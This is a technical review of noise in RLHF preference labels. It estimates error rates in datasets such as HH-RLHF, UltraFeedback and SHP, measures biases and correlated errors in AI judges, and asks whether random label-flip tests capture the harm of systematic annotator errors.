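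*Fatigue and inattention.* The evidence comes from other labelling tasks. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical consecutive labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, and the growth was consistent for two of the three people. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the same batches. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They spent 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 on each of the rest, and those who took longer were more accurate. They corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the annotation rules.

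Some forms of fatigue cause errors that resemble random flips. A tired annotator who keeps marking the first response will be wrong about half the time if the order is random, whatever the responses contain. An annotator who skims, however, will mostly miss the mistakes that take effort to find. In a preference task, the annotator's errors would probably be concentrated in pairs like the Berlin one, where B has one wrong year in three paragraphs.

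*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses margin-dependent flips, which make errors more likely on close calls, and describes them as more realistic than uniform noise. The margin dependence is a modelling choice, and the paper reports no measured error rate for it.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, looked directly for hard pairs. They had 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, label 720 pairs from HH-RLHF in two formats. The annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and at a different time picked the better of the two and scored how much better it was. Two people labelled each pair. In the comparison format, they chose the same response for 59% of the pairs and gave strongly opposed scores for 13%.

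If some pairs were inherently hard, the same pairs should have caused disagreement in both formats. The overlap was only 25%, not far above the 10 to 15% expected by chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends mostly on the format and the annotators, which counts against the idea that errors fall on a fixed set of difficult pairs. However, two annotators are too few to measure a pair's difficulty reliably, so the real overlap is probably higher.

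### Biases measured in AI judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges for bias toward one position. They presented pairs in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins departed from one half. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human labels, the departure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Frontier models generally did better than small ones, but GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083. Asking a judge the same question again does not reveal this bias, since Qwen 3 8B also had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, at 0.992.

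Nishimori and colleagues' proof that order-related errors are equivalent to random flips requires the bias to be equally strong on every pair, and that condition appears to fail. Swapping the order of the responses changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of comparisons in MT-Bench and 17% in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. The rate rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, although it fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For most judges, then, the errors that remain after shuffling the order are more common on harder pairs, so they are closer to margin-dependent flips than to random ones.

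Norman and colleagues found that, for every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers was below 0.011. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially, but they used a single rubric and caution against generalising. The result is hard to interpret because longer answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation.

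Other studies do find a length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) checked which response in each pair was longer and found that most of its judges preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalised filler but still rewarded completeness. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests models that judge text and images together, compared responses with wordier versions of the same content and found the judges more vulnerable to verbosity than to order. Since the size and even the direction of the bias vary between judges, no single rule for flipping labels by length can represent them all.

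A judge's bias towards its own output is harder to establish. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own text simply because the text is better. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to give their own responses higher scores, but average scores alone do not rule out that those responses were better. In *Judging the Judges*, preferences between model families varied from judge to judge and did not always favour the judge's own family. Where the bias exists, its errors resemble those of the annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response.

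### Errors shared between judges

Developers often try to improve AI labels by keeping only the pairs on which several judges agree. This works well if the judges make their mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far this holds, using the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges, $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each, had an average correlation of 0.21 on 1,133 pairs. They were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4.

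The figure for the three frontier models may be too high. If a reference label is wrong, accurate judges will all appear to make the same error on that pair. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels at random barely changed the correlation among the ten open-weight judges. That result is weak evidence about judges that disagree with the reference on only 8% of pairs, because a few wrong reference labels could account for much of that 8%.

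Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared AI judges with a firmer reference, the majority label of 100 people per item. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, their votes were worth only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models wrongly chose "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the items had that label. The models thus tended to make mistakes on the same items and to favour one wrong label. The task was not preference labelling, but Kohli found a similar result on preference pairs, where the votes were worth 2.0 independent votes.

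### When averaging makes errors look random

One defence of random flips is that individual biases should cancel across the many annotators of a large dataset. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) set out when this is true. They hypothesise that stress during annotation may change what raters reward, but have not yet tested this. If such effects are independent across raters and over time, and centred on a stable preference, they act like extra label noise and averaging weakens them. If many raters shift in the same direction, the shift survives averaging even when each rater works independently.

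The length example shows the difference when nine independent annotators vote on each pair. With random flips at 18%, the majority is wrong on only about 1% of pairs. With the length bias, the majority is almost never wrong where the longer response is better, but it is wrong on 90% of the pairs where the shorter one is better, compared with 70% for a single annotator. The overall noise rate stays at 18%, and almost all of it now falls on pairs where the shorter response is better.

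Averaging does work if the annotators' biases oppose each other. Suppose half of them favour long answers as in the example and the other half favour short ones equally strongly. Each kind of pair then has an error rate of 37.5%, and with respect to length the pooled labels look like random flips at that rate. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that real biases cancel in this way. It compared which traits annotators preferred in three human datasets and found that the strength of preference for most traits was similar across the datasets. One exception was politeness, which annotators favoured in the other two datasets but not in the arena data.

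Human annotators seem more independent of one another than AI judges. By Kohli's measure, panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 on the same tasks. Adding the last four models raised the AI panel's total by only 0.22 of an effective vote. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number more, from 1.9 to 3.8, by adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones. But the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% of the three best judges alone.

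## How many labels in public preference datasets are wrong

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF range from 15% to 39%. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in method. Each estimate measures how often a model's choice differs from the recorded label, and those models make mistakes too. None of the researchers had human experts relabel the data.

Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source library that searches for mislabelled data, on five datasets. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on each of two human-labelled datasets and counted the pairs where the model's scores contradicted the label. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro check random samples of HH-RLHF. The table also includes Cho and colleagues' figure for UltraFeedback.

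| Dataset | Source of the labels | Estimated share wrong | What contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, training | people | 39.0% | a classifier, through Cleanlab |
| HH-RLHF, training | people | 25% | a reward model trained on the same labels |
| HH-RLHF, training | people | 14.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| HH-RLHF, test | people | 18.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| TL;DR | people | 20% | a reward model trained on the same labels |
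| SHP | people | 47.8% | a classifier, through Cleanlab |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 6.1% | a classifier, through Cleanlab |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 22.9% | an independent reward model |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% | a classifier, through Cleanlab |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 1.4% | a classifier, through Cleanlab |

TL;DR contains comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, SHP's preferences come from votes on Reddit comments, and HelpSteer is Nvidia's set of rated responses.

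### Flags from a classifier

Cleanlab uses confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. With two classes, good and bad, it works as follows.

1. Train a classifier on the labels as given, and predict the class probabilities of each example with a model that did not train on it.
2. Average the predicted probability of "good" over all examples labelled good. This average is the threshold for good. Compute a threshold for bad in the same way.
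3. Count an example labelled good as probably bad if its predicted probability of "bad" reaches the threshold for bad, and the reverse for examples labelled bad.
4. Scale these counts up to the full dataset, because step 3 leaves out examples that reach neither threshold.

The thresholds correct for a classifier that is too confident about one class, but not for one that can barely tell the classes apart. Suppose that every label is right, and that the classifier's scores for good and bad examples follow two bell curves of equal width whose averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart. The method counts a good example as bad when it scores below the average bad example. This happens to a share $\Phi(-d)$ of the good examples, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Half of the good examples reach the threshold for good, so the estimated error rate is $\Phi(-d)/(\Phi(-d) + \tfrac{1}{2})$.

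| Gap $d$ | Chance that a good example outscores a bad one | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 4% |
| 1 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The true error rate is zero in every row. A classifier that is right 64% of the time would produce about the figure that Pan and colleagues report for HH-RLHF, even if the dataset had no errors.

Pan and colleagues' classifier was probably weak on HH-RLHF. They count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they seem to have classified single responses instead of pairs. A response's label records only whether it beat one other response. A correct one-line answer that lost to a fuller correct answer is labeled "bad", and a classifier given only that answer cannot predict the label. In their training experiments with HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, they instead used ratings of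 each response on a fixed scale, split into high and low. If the error estimates use the same labels, the classifier had an easier task on these three datasets, which could explain much of the gap between 1–6% and 39–48%. They do not state which classifier produced the flags, so its accuracy is unknown.

SHP's figure of 47.8% cannot be a rate of random errors. If it were, even a perfect predictor would agree with only 52% of the labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, list a reward model that disagreed with 26.3% of SHP's labels and so agreed with about 74%. Likewise, random errors at 39% in HH-RLHF would cap agreement at 61%, but a model that Song and colleagues trained agreed with 68.5% of the test labels. An estimate near 50% most likely means the classifier learned almost nothing about the labels.

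Errors that follow a pattern could exceed this cap, because a model can learn to predict them. But confident learning would miss many of them, since it flags labels that break the patterns in the data. In the earlier length example, a classifier that had learned only to prefer longer responses would flag the 10% of labels that favour the shorter one. A high-loss filter drops the same labels, and most of them are correct. The estimate would also be too low, because 18% of all labels are wrong.

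Low estimates can also miss errors because of how ratings become labels. If GPT-4 gave the better of two UltraFeedback responses an 8 and the worse one a 9, both would count as high and neither would look mislabelled, but the pair would train a model to prefer the worse response. This may partly explain why Cho and colleagues' reward model, which compared pairs, contradicted almost four times as many UltraFeedback labels as Cleanlab flagged.

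The choice of estimator affects how researchers set up their tests. Pan and colleagues cite the low estimated error rates for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF to justify treating the original labels as correct before flipping some of them.

### Reward models that contradict their own training labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues needed reference labels for experiments on combining AI labels with a small number of human ones. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on all the original human labels, then swapped each label where the model scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

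The approach comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which used a group of reward models to flag pairs. Using a group averages out random variation between training runs, but not a bias that every model learns from the same labels.

A reward model that memorises its training data will reproduce the wrong labels in it, which lowers the estimate of how many labels are wrong, while a weak model will contradict many correct labels, which raises it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues say that a pair can receive a low or negative score because the model detects no strong sign of quality in either response, or because the pair conflicts with stronger patterns elsewhere in the data. Either could happen when the label is correct. Wang and colleagues add that the two responses usually come from the same model and that most pairs show only a weak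 preference. On such pairs, a small error in the reward model can reverse the order.

To check whether the swaps helped, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO separately on the original and the swapped labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model on 4,000 test prompts. The win rate on HH-RLHF rose from 51.0% with the original labels to 55.7% with the swapped ones. On TL;DR it rose from 59.4% to 60.2%, which is within sampling error. Xu and colleagues conclude that swapping corrected more labels than it made wrong.

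If that is right, more than half of the swapped labels in HH-RLHF were wrong, so the original error rate was above 12.5%. The win rates do not give a more precise estimate. Swapping also makes the labels more consistent, and a model may learn more from consistent labels whether or not they are more accurate. After the swaps, other reward models reached 91.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF's test pairs, while a different model, from Song and colleagues, agreed with 68.5% of the original test labels. This difference is probably partly because a reward model had decided which labels to keep.

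### An audit of HH-RLHF by AI arbitrators

Song and colleagues looked for bad labels before any preference training. They showed Qwen3.5-9B a conversation with both responses and recorded the probability it gave the human's choice. They then repeated this 15 times, each time adding one of the 15 nearest labelled pairs to the prompt as an example. Some labels became much less probable after the examples, and others had been very improbable to begin with. They flagged the roughly 5% of pairs with the most unusual shifts.

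Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was objectively wrong. It was prompted to disregard toss-ups and to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. In one confirmed error, a user who had been drinking felt fine to drive, and the human annotator preferred a response suggesting that the user try driving as a test over one that advised taking a bus or an Uber.

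| Split of HH-RLHF | Flagged pairs with a wrong label | Random pairs with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 32.4% of 8,485 | 14.9% of 1,490 |
| Test | 31.5% of about 450 | 18.4% |

The error rate among the random pairs is the estimate for the whole dataset. A second random sample of 350 training pairs gave 19.7%, so 15 to 20% is a fair range for this arbitrator. The flagged pairs have a higher error rate but contain only a small share of the errors. If 18.4% of the 8,552 test labels are wrong, there are about 1,570 errors, and only about 140 of them are among the flagged pairs.

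Song and colleagues also had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same 448 flagged test pairs. Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4% of them, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. Any two arbitrators agreed on 60 to 68% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. If each had called labels wrong at the same rate but independently of the others, any two would have agreed on 53 to 57% and all three on 33%. So the arbitrators agreed more often than chance would predict, but chance would produce much of their agreement. If Claude were also stricter than Gemini by the same proportion on random pairs, the 18.4% would fall to about 12%.

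Other models also tended to reject the labels that the arbitrators judged wrong. Song and colleagues asked three smaller models which response was better. Across the whole test split, these models disagreed with the human label on 35 to 39% of pairs. They disagreed on 73 to 83% of the 191 errors that Gemini confirmed, and on 87 to 95% of the 38 that all three arbitrators confirmed. However, they also disagreed with the human label on 53 to 61% of the flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the flagging step selects labels that a language model finds improbable. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share the arbitrators' preferences, as AI judges often make the same errors.

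The arbitrators may also have applied a different standard from the annotators. HH-RLHF contains conversations about helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so an annotator who correctly chose the more helpful reply could still have broken the arbitrators' rule that harmlessness comes first.

Song and colleagues then repaired the test split by swapping 142 labels and removing 49 pairs where Gemini had judged both the pair's label and its neighbour's label wrong. They scored models by reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which DPO had raised the probability of the labelled winner more than that of the loser. For Qwen3.5-9B trained on the original training data, accuracy rose from 68.45% on the raw test labels to 69.18% on the repaired ones. For the same model trained on repaired training data, it rose from 68.96% to 69.77%. The test repair raised both scores by less than a point and did not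 change which was higher.

The changes are small because the repair changed only about 2% of the pairs. On the 142 swapped labels, the first model agreed with the new label 69% of the time and with the old one 31% of the time. If the estimated 1,570 errors were all like these, repairing every one would raise the model's measured accuracy by about 7 points, to roughly 75%. Even a perfect model would score no more than 82% on the raw labels.

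Processing errors account for very few of the wrong labels. Song and colleagues excluded 310 of the 160,800 training pairs (0.2%) because the two responses followed different conversations, which makes comparing them meaningless.

### Where the figure of 20 to 40% comes from

Gao and colleagues write that 20 to 40% of the preference pairs used to train language models are noisy. They define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as experts' preferences. This range summarises a table of other papers' results that mixes three kinds of comparison.

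| Whose preferences count as noisy | Reference for the comparison | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| People, on MT-Bench | probably other people | 19–37% |
| AI judges, on five datasets | human labels | 15–41% |
| Reward models, on four datasets | human labels | 21–37% |

Only the top row concerns mistakes by people. Gao and colleagues describe it as the error rate of crowd workers, measured against a ground truth such as expert labels. But its numbers appear to be rates of disagreement between human judges. In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, human judges agreed on 81% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included, so they disagreed on 19% and 37%.

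In the other two rows, the noisy label is the model's preference, measured against the human label. For TL;DR, Gao and colleagues list reward models that disagreed with 21 to 27% of the human labels and treat this as the reward models' error rate. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues found a reward model that disagreed with 20% of the human labels in the same dataset, but treated this as the annotators' error rate. The disagreement probably includes errors by both the models and the annotators. If the reward model and the annotators erred independently and equally often, 20% disagreement would mean that each was wrong about 11% of the time.

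The relevant row depends on who labelled the dataset. For data labelled by an AI judge, such as UltraFeedback, the judge's disagreement with people is a reasonable rough measure of its error rate. For human-labelled data such as HH-RLHF, this disagreement mainly measures how well the judge predicts people's labels, so the 20 to 40% range is weak support for randomly flipping 20 to 40% of human labels.

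### Why disagreement between annotators is not an error rate

If every pair has one correct label and two annotators each get it wrong independently with probability $e$, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. Disagreement of 19 to 37% would then correspond to an error rate of 11 to 25% for each annotator, so using the disagreement rate as the error rate would overstate the error rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

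Disagreement can also understate annotators' errors if they share a bias, because they then often make the same mistake on the same pair. In the length example, two independent annotators would disagree on 9.5% of the pairs whose better response is longer and on 42% of the rest, or 16% overall. The formula would give an error rate of 9% from that 16%, half the true rate of 18%.

Some pairs have no single correct label, for example when readers differ in how long an answer they want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this preference ambiguity and separates it from annotators' mistakes. A cautious answer may suit a medical question but annoy people in casual conversation. Two groups with opposite tastes could disagree about half the time without anyone making a mistake.

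A panel of experts can settle whether the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 or 1991, but not how much history a reader wants with the answer. Error rates for preference data are therefore clearest for pairs where one response contains a factual mistake or breaks a stated rule.

### What existing errors do to the flip test

The random-flip test adds errors to labels that already contain some. Let $b$ be the share of labels that are wrong before the test and $a$ the share that the program flips at random. A label ends up wrong if it was wrong and the program left it alone, which has probability $b(1-a)$, or if it was right and the program flipped it, which has probability $a(1-b)$. The total is

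$$b(1-a) + a(1-b) = a + b - 2ab$$

With $b$ at 25% and $a$ at 20%, 35% of labels are wrong in total. The program makes 15% of all labels newly wrong and corrects 5% by accident. This holds for any kind of original error, because the program picks pairs without regard to whether their labels are right.

The table gives the total share of wrong labels for four possible starting points, which correspond to Cleanlab's figure for UltraFeedback, Gemini's for the HH-RLHF test split, and the reward model's and Cleanlab's for HH-RLHF. All figures are percentages.

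| Wrong before the test | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 24 | 32 | 41 |
| 18 | 18 | 24 | 31 | 37 | 44 |
| 25 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| 39 | 39 | 41 | 43 | 46 | 48 |

Every row has some wrong labels even in the 0% column. If the third row is correct, a fall in performance reported between 0 and 40% flips occurs between 25 and 45% wrong labels, so the flips raise the share of wrong labels by 20 points instead of 40. A method with a flat curve may therefore be robust, or it may have lost most of its performance before any labels were flipped. Researchers usually can't tell which from its score with no flips, because they have no model trained on correct labels to compare it with.

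Since random errors at rate $\eta$ multiply every lead over 50% by $1-2\eta$, the formula above gives

$$1 - 2(a + b - 2ab) = (1-2a)(1-2b)$$

If 25% of the original labels were wrong at random, those errors would already have halved every lead. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels then multiplies the remaining lead by 0.6, so a 40-point lead shrinks to 20 and then to 12.

Original label errors also affect corrections that use the true noise rate. When Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the rate at which they had flipped UltraFeedback's labels, the correction could at best undo their own flips and leave the original errors in place. If the original errors were random, the correct setting would be the total error rate after flipping, which researchers may not know even when they control the flip rate exactly. With 25% original errors and 20% flips, for example, the correct setting would be 35%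 instead of 20%.

When the original errors have a pattern, random flips partly hide it. In the length example, 70% of the labels are wrong on pairs whose better response is shorter. Flipping 20% of labels at random reduces this to 62%, because the flips correct more of these labels than they spoil. On the other pairs, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 23%. The share of all labels that favour the longer response falls from 90% to 74%, and at 40% flips it falls to 58%. So the higher the flip rate, the more random the errors in the training data look, even if the annotators' own errors did not look random.

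## Whether the kind of error changes the damage

A random-flip test can predict the harm from annotators' mistakes only if the same number of wrong labels does about the same harm, whichever labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues tested this with three simulated annotators and concluded that the damage depends on the noise rate, regardless of the kind of noise. Comparisons of human and simulated labels on video games and robot tasks suggest that the kind of error does matter.

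### Three simulated annotators

The experiments date from 2024 and use Google's T5 models, which are small and old by 2026 standards. Gao and colleagues ran the same procedure on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts from TL;DR and answering helpfulness dialogues from HH-RLHF.

1. Train an 11-billion-parameter T5 on the human preference pairs. This "gold" reward model, $r^*$, supplies the reference labels.
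2. Train a 770-million-parameter T5 on example answers, sample eight responses from it for each prompt, and group them at random into four pairs.
3. Let a simulated annotator label the pairs from the gold scores, with errors at a chosen rate between 5 and 50%.
4. Train the smaller model with DPO on those labels, and use $r^*$ to judge its win rate against the model from before DPO.

Because the gold model defines every reference label, the experimenters know the total noise rate, unlike in flip tests on released datasets.

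The annotators differ in how likely they are to mislabel a pair. If $g$ is the gold score of the better response minus that of the worse one, the error probabilities are

$$e_{\text{random}} = \eta, \qquad e_{\text{stochastic}} = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{g}{\gamma}\right), \qquad e_{\text{Gaussian}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\delta}\right)$$

The random annotator makes careless slips. The stochastic one follows the Bradley–Terry formula and represents people who are inconsistent on close calls. The Gaussian one represents an imperfect reward model. It adds a random error, drawn from a bell curve of width $\delta$, to each gold score and prefers the response with the higher total. Errors increase with $\gamma$ for the stochastic annotator and with $\delta$ for the Gaussian one, and Gao and colleagues raised these values in small steps until the error rate on 1,000 sampled pairs reached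 the target. On TL;DR, a $\gamma$ of 0.9 gave 20% errors and a $\gamma$ of 3.9 gave 40%. The stochastic and Gaussian annotators both produce what this report calls margin-dependent flips.

At equal noise rates, the three annotators' errors did similar harm on both tasks, with no significant differences over five to ten training runs per setting. Below 30% noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat its starting point more than half the time, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it won less than half the time, so DPO had made it worse.

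The steep drop at high noise rates fits the theoretical bounds described earlier. Under those bounds, learning needs about 6 times as many labels at 30% noise as it would with clean labels, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%. The experiments kept the number of labels fixed.

### Why the three did similar harm

Random flips multiply every lead by $1-2\eta$. When the error probability $e$ differs between pairs, errors multiply each pair's lead by $1-2e$ instead. The average of $e$ over the dataset is the noise rate $\eta$, so the average factor is $1-2\eta$ however the errors are spread. The table shows this for three hypothetical datasets with 18% wrong labels each. The last is the length example from earlier.

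| Errors (18% overall) | Factor on one group of pairs | Factor on the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.64 on all pairs | | 0.64 |
| Margin-dependent: 2% on clear pairs, 34% on close ones | 0.96 on the clear half | 0.32 on the close half | 0.64 |
| Length-biased | 0.90 where the better response is longer (80% of pairs) | −0.40 where it is shorter (20%) | 0.64 |

With unlimited labels, a model would order every pair correctly if the errors were random or margin-dependent, but it would order a fifth of the pairs wrongly if they were length-biased, even though the average factor is the same. The noise rate is therefore a reasonable guide to damage as long as no kind of pair has a negative factor.

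None of the simulated annotators has a content bias. Their error probabilities are either constant or depend only on the gold reward gap, so length, tone and authorship can affect errors only through the gold score. The error probabilities also stay below one half until the labels become pure noise.

The stochastic and Gaussian annotators are also nearly the same. Their choice probabilities follow a logistic curve and a cumulative normal curve, respectively, which differ by less than one percentage point everywhere once matched in width. Each response appears in only one pair, so the Gaussian errors do not carry over from one pair to another. A real reward model that overrates long answers, by contrast, would make the same mistake across many pairs.

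The gold model may also hide some biases. It was trained on human labels, so if it learned from them to score long answers higher, length counts as quality both when it labels the pairs and when it evaluates the trained model.

Gao and colleagues drew on B-Pref, which includes a "myopic" simulated teacher that judges a clip only by its last part. This comes close to a content bias. They left this teacher out because people don't usually judge a text by its ending. That is a fair reason, but they didn't replace it with an equivalent for text, such as a preference for length. They acknowledge that other kinds of noise may exist, that several kinds can occur together, and that they tested only one at a time.

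Their result is good evidence that random flips can stand in for errors on close calls, at least when performance is measured by win rate. Im and Li's theory, which covers a simplified setting, is consistent with this. Their result is not evidence about errors that favour one type of response.

### Filtering helped only when errors followed the margin

The kind of error did matter when Gao and colleagues tried to repair the damage. They gave each pair a confidence, $\sigma(g)$, and trained only on pairs above a threshold. Confidence is lowest for a tie, at 0.5, so the filter measures how far apart the two responses are and ignores the label.

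A stochastic annotator with $\gamma = 0.9$ mislabels about 20% of TL;DR pairs. The formula gives an error rate of 36% for pairs with a gap of 0.5, 18% at a gap of 1.39 and 3% at a gap of 3. A threshold of 0.8 removes every pair with a gap below 1.39, the pairs with the highest error rates. With random flips, the error rate is 20% at every gap, so the same filter discards data without lowering the noise rate.

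The experimental results matched this arithmetic. At a threshold of 0.8, filtering improved the win rate at all noise rates on both tasks for the stochastic and Gaussian annotators, although it removed more than half of the pairs. It did not help against random flips. A threshold of 0.99 left so little data that performance fell under every kind of noise.

A developer who had tested this filter only with random flips would have rejected it. However, the experiment overstates the filter's usefulness, because the confidence came from the gold model, and anyone with the gold scores could simply correct the labels. In practice, the confidence would come from a model with its own errors, perhaps the same ones the annotators make.

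Gao and colleagues also tried general defences against overfitting. A larger $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, mostly didn't help and sometimes hurt performance. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, hurt performance significantly.

### Flat curves for reward models

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models on them. They write that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped, but accuracy in their figures varies more than this suggests. The table gives each reward model's accuracy at 30% flips as a percentage of its best accuracy on the dataset's evaluation pairs. Each column is for a different base language model.

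| Dataset | OPT-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| LMSYS (Chatbot Arena votes) | 94.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 90.7 |

These percentages make the damage look smaller than it is, because a model that guesses is already right half the time. If the best accuracy is 70%, a model that keeps 95% of it scores 66.5% and has lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. A model that keeps 78.9%, as Llama2-7B does on HH-RLHF, scores about 55% and has lost about three quarters of that advantage. The same flips can therefore cause slight or severe damage, depending on the dataset and the model.

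HH-RLHF was the most fragile dataset for three of the four models. Shen and colleagues suggest that its original labels may be noisier, which fits the earlier estimates. If 25% of them were wrong at random, flipping another 30% at random would leave 40% wrong, in the range where win rates fell steeply in the T5 experiments. But they also found that the two responses in a pair are much more alike in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, and Im and Li's theory predicts less tolerance for noise when examples are hard to separate. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The fourth model, Llama2-7B-chat, was most robust on HH-RLHF, perhaps because its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset with unflipped labels.

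Accuracy also doesn't measure some of the change. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities gathered around 50%, as the shrinkage formula implies, but most pairs stayed in the right order. On UltraFeedback, with Llama2-7B-chat, the gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. The noisier model was better calibrated only because it was less sure of everything. A language model trained against such rewards would receive a weaker signal.

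All of these reward models are from 2024 or earlier, and the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. Shen and colleagues used only random flips, so their experiment doesn't show whether another kind of error would produce the same flat curve.

### Ratings off by one level

Some datasets record how much better one response is than the other. HelpSteer2's labels run from −3 (the first response is much worse) through 0 (a tie) to +3 (the first response is much better). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, built a reward model for such labels. The model computes the difference between the two responses' rewards and learns cut points that divide the range of differences into intervals, one for each label.

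To test this, they corrupted a share of the training labels in one of two ways. Shift noise moves a label up or down one level with equal probability, and arbitrary noise replaces it with one of the seven labels chosen at random. The model was Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are average accuracies on two public tests of reward models, RewardBench and RM-Bench, where guessing gives about 0.5.

| Labels corrupted | RewardBench, shift | RewardBench, arbitrary | RM-Bench, shift | RM-Bench, arbitrary |
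|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 0.673 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.669 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.655 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 0.647 | 0.452 |

Even when every label was off by one level, the model did as well as with clean labels, while arbitrary labels eventually left it performing at chance. Most of the difference comes from how many preferences each kind of noise reverses. A shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't make the worse response the preferred one. An arbitrary label reverses a clear preference three times in seven. At 50% corruption, arbitrary noise therefore reverses about 21% of the clear preferences and shift noise reverses none, so the two columns compare different rates of reversed preferences.

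The arbitrary column can be compared with the flip tests, because replacing a share $c$ of the labels with random ones multiplies the average lead by $1-c$, as flipping a share $c/2$ would. So 50% arbitrary labels correspond to 25% flips. At that level, the model kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing on RewardBench.

Afsharrad and colleagues choose the direction of each shift at random, with equal odds, so the shifts largely cancel out. They nonetheless call the shifts "systematic" and say they represent annotators who consistently over- or underrate the strength of a preference. They did not test shifts in a consistent direction, such as always toward the longer response, which would turn many ties into preferences for length.

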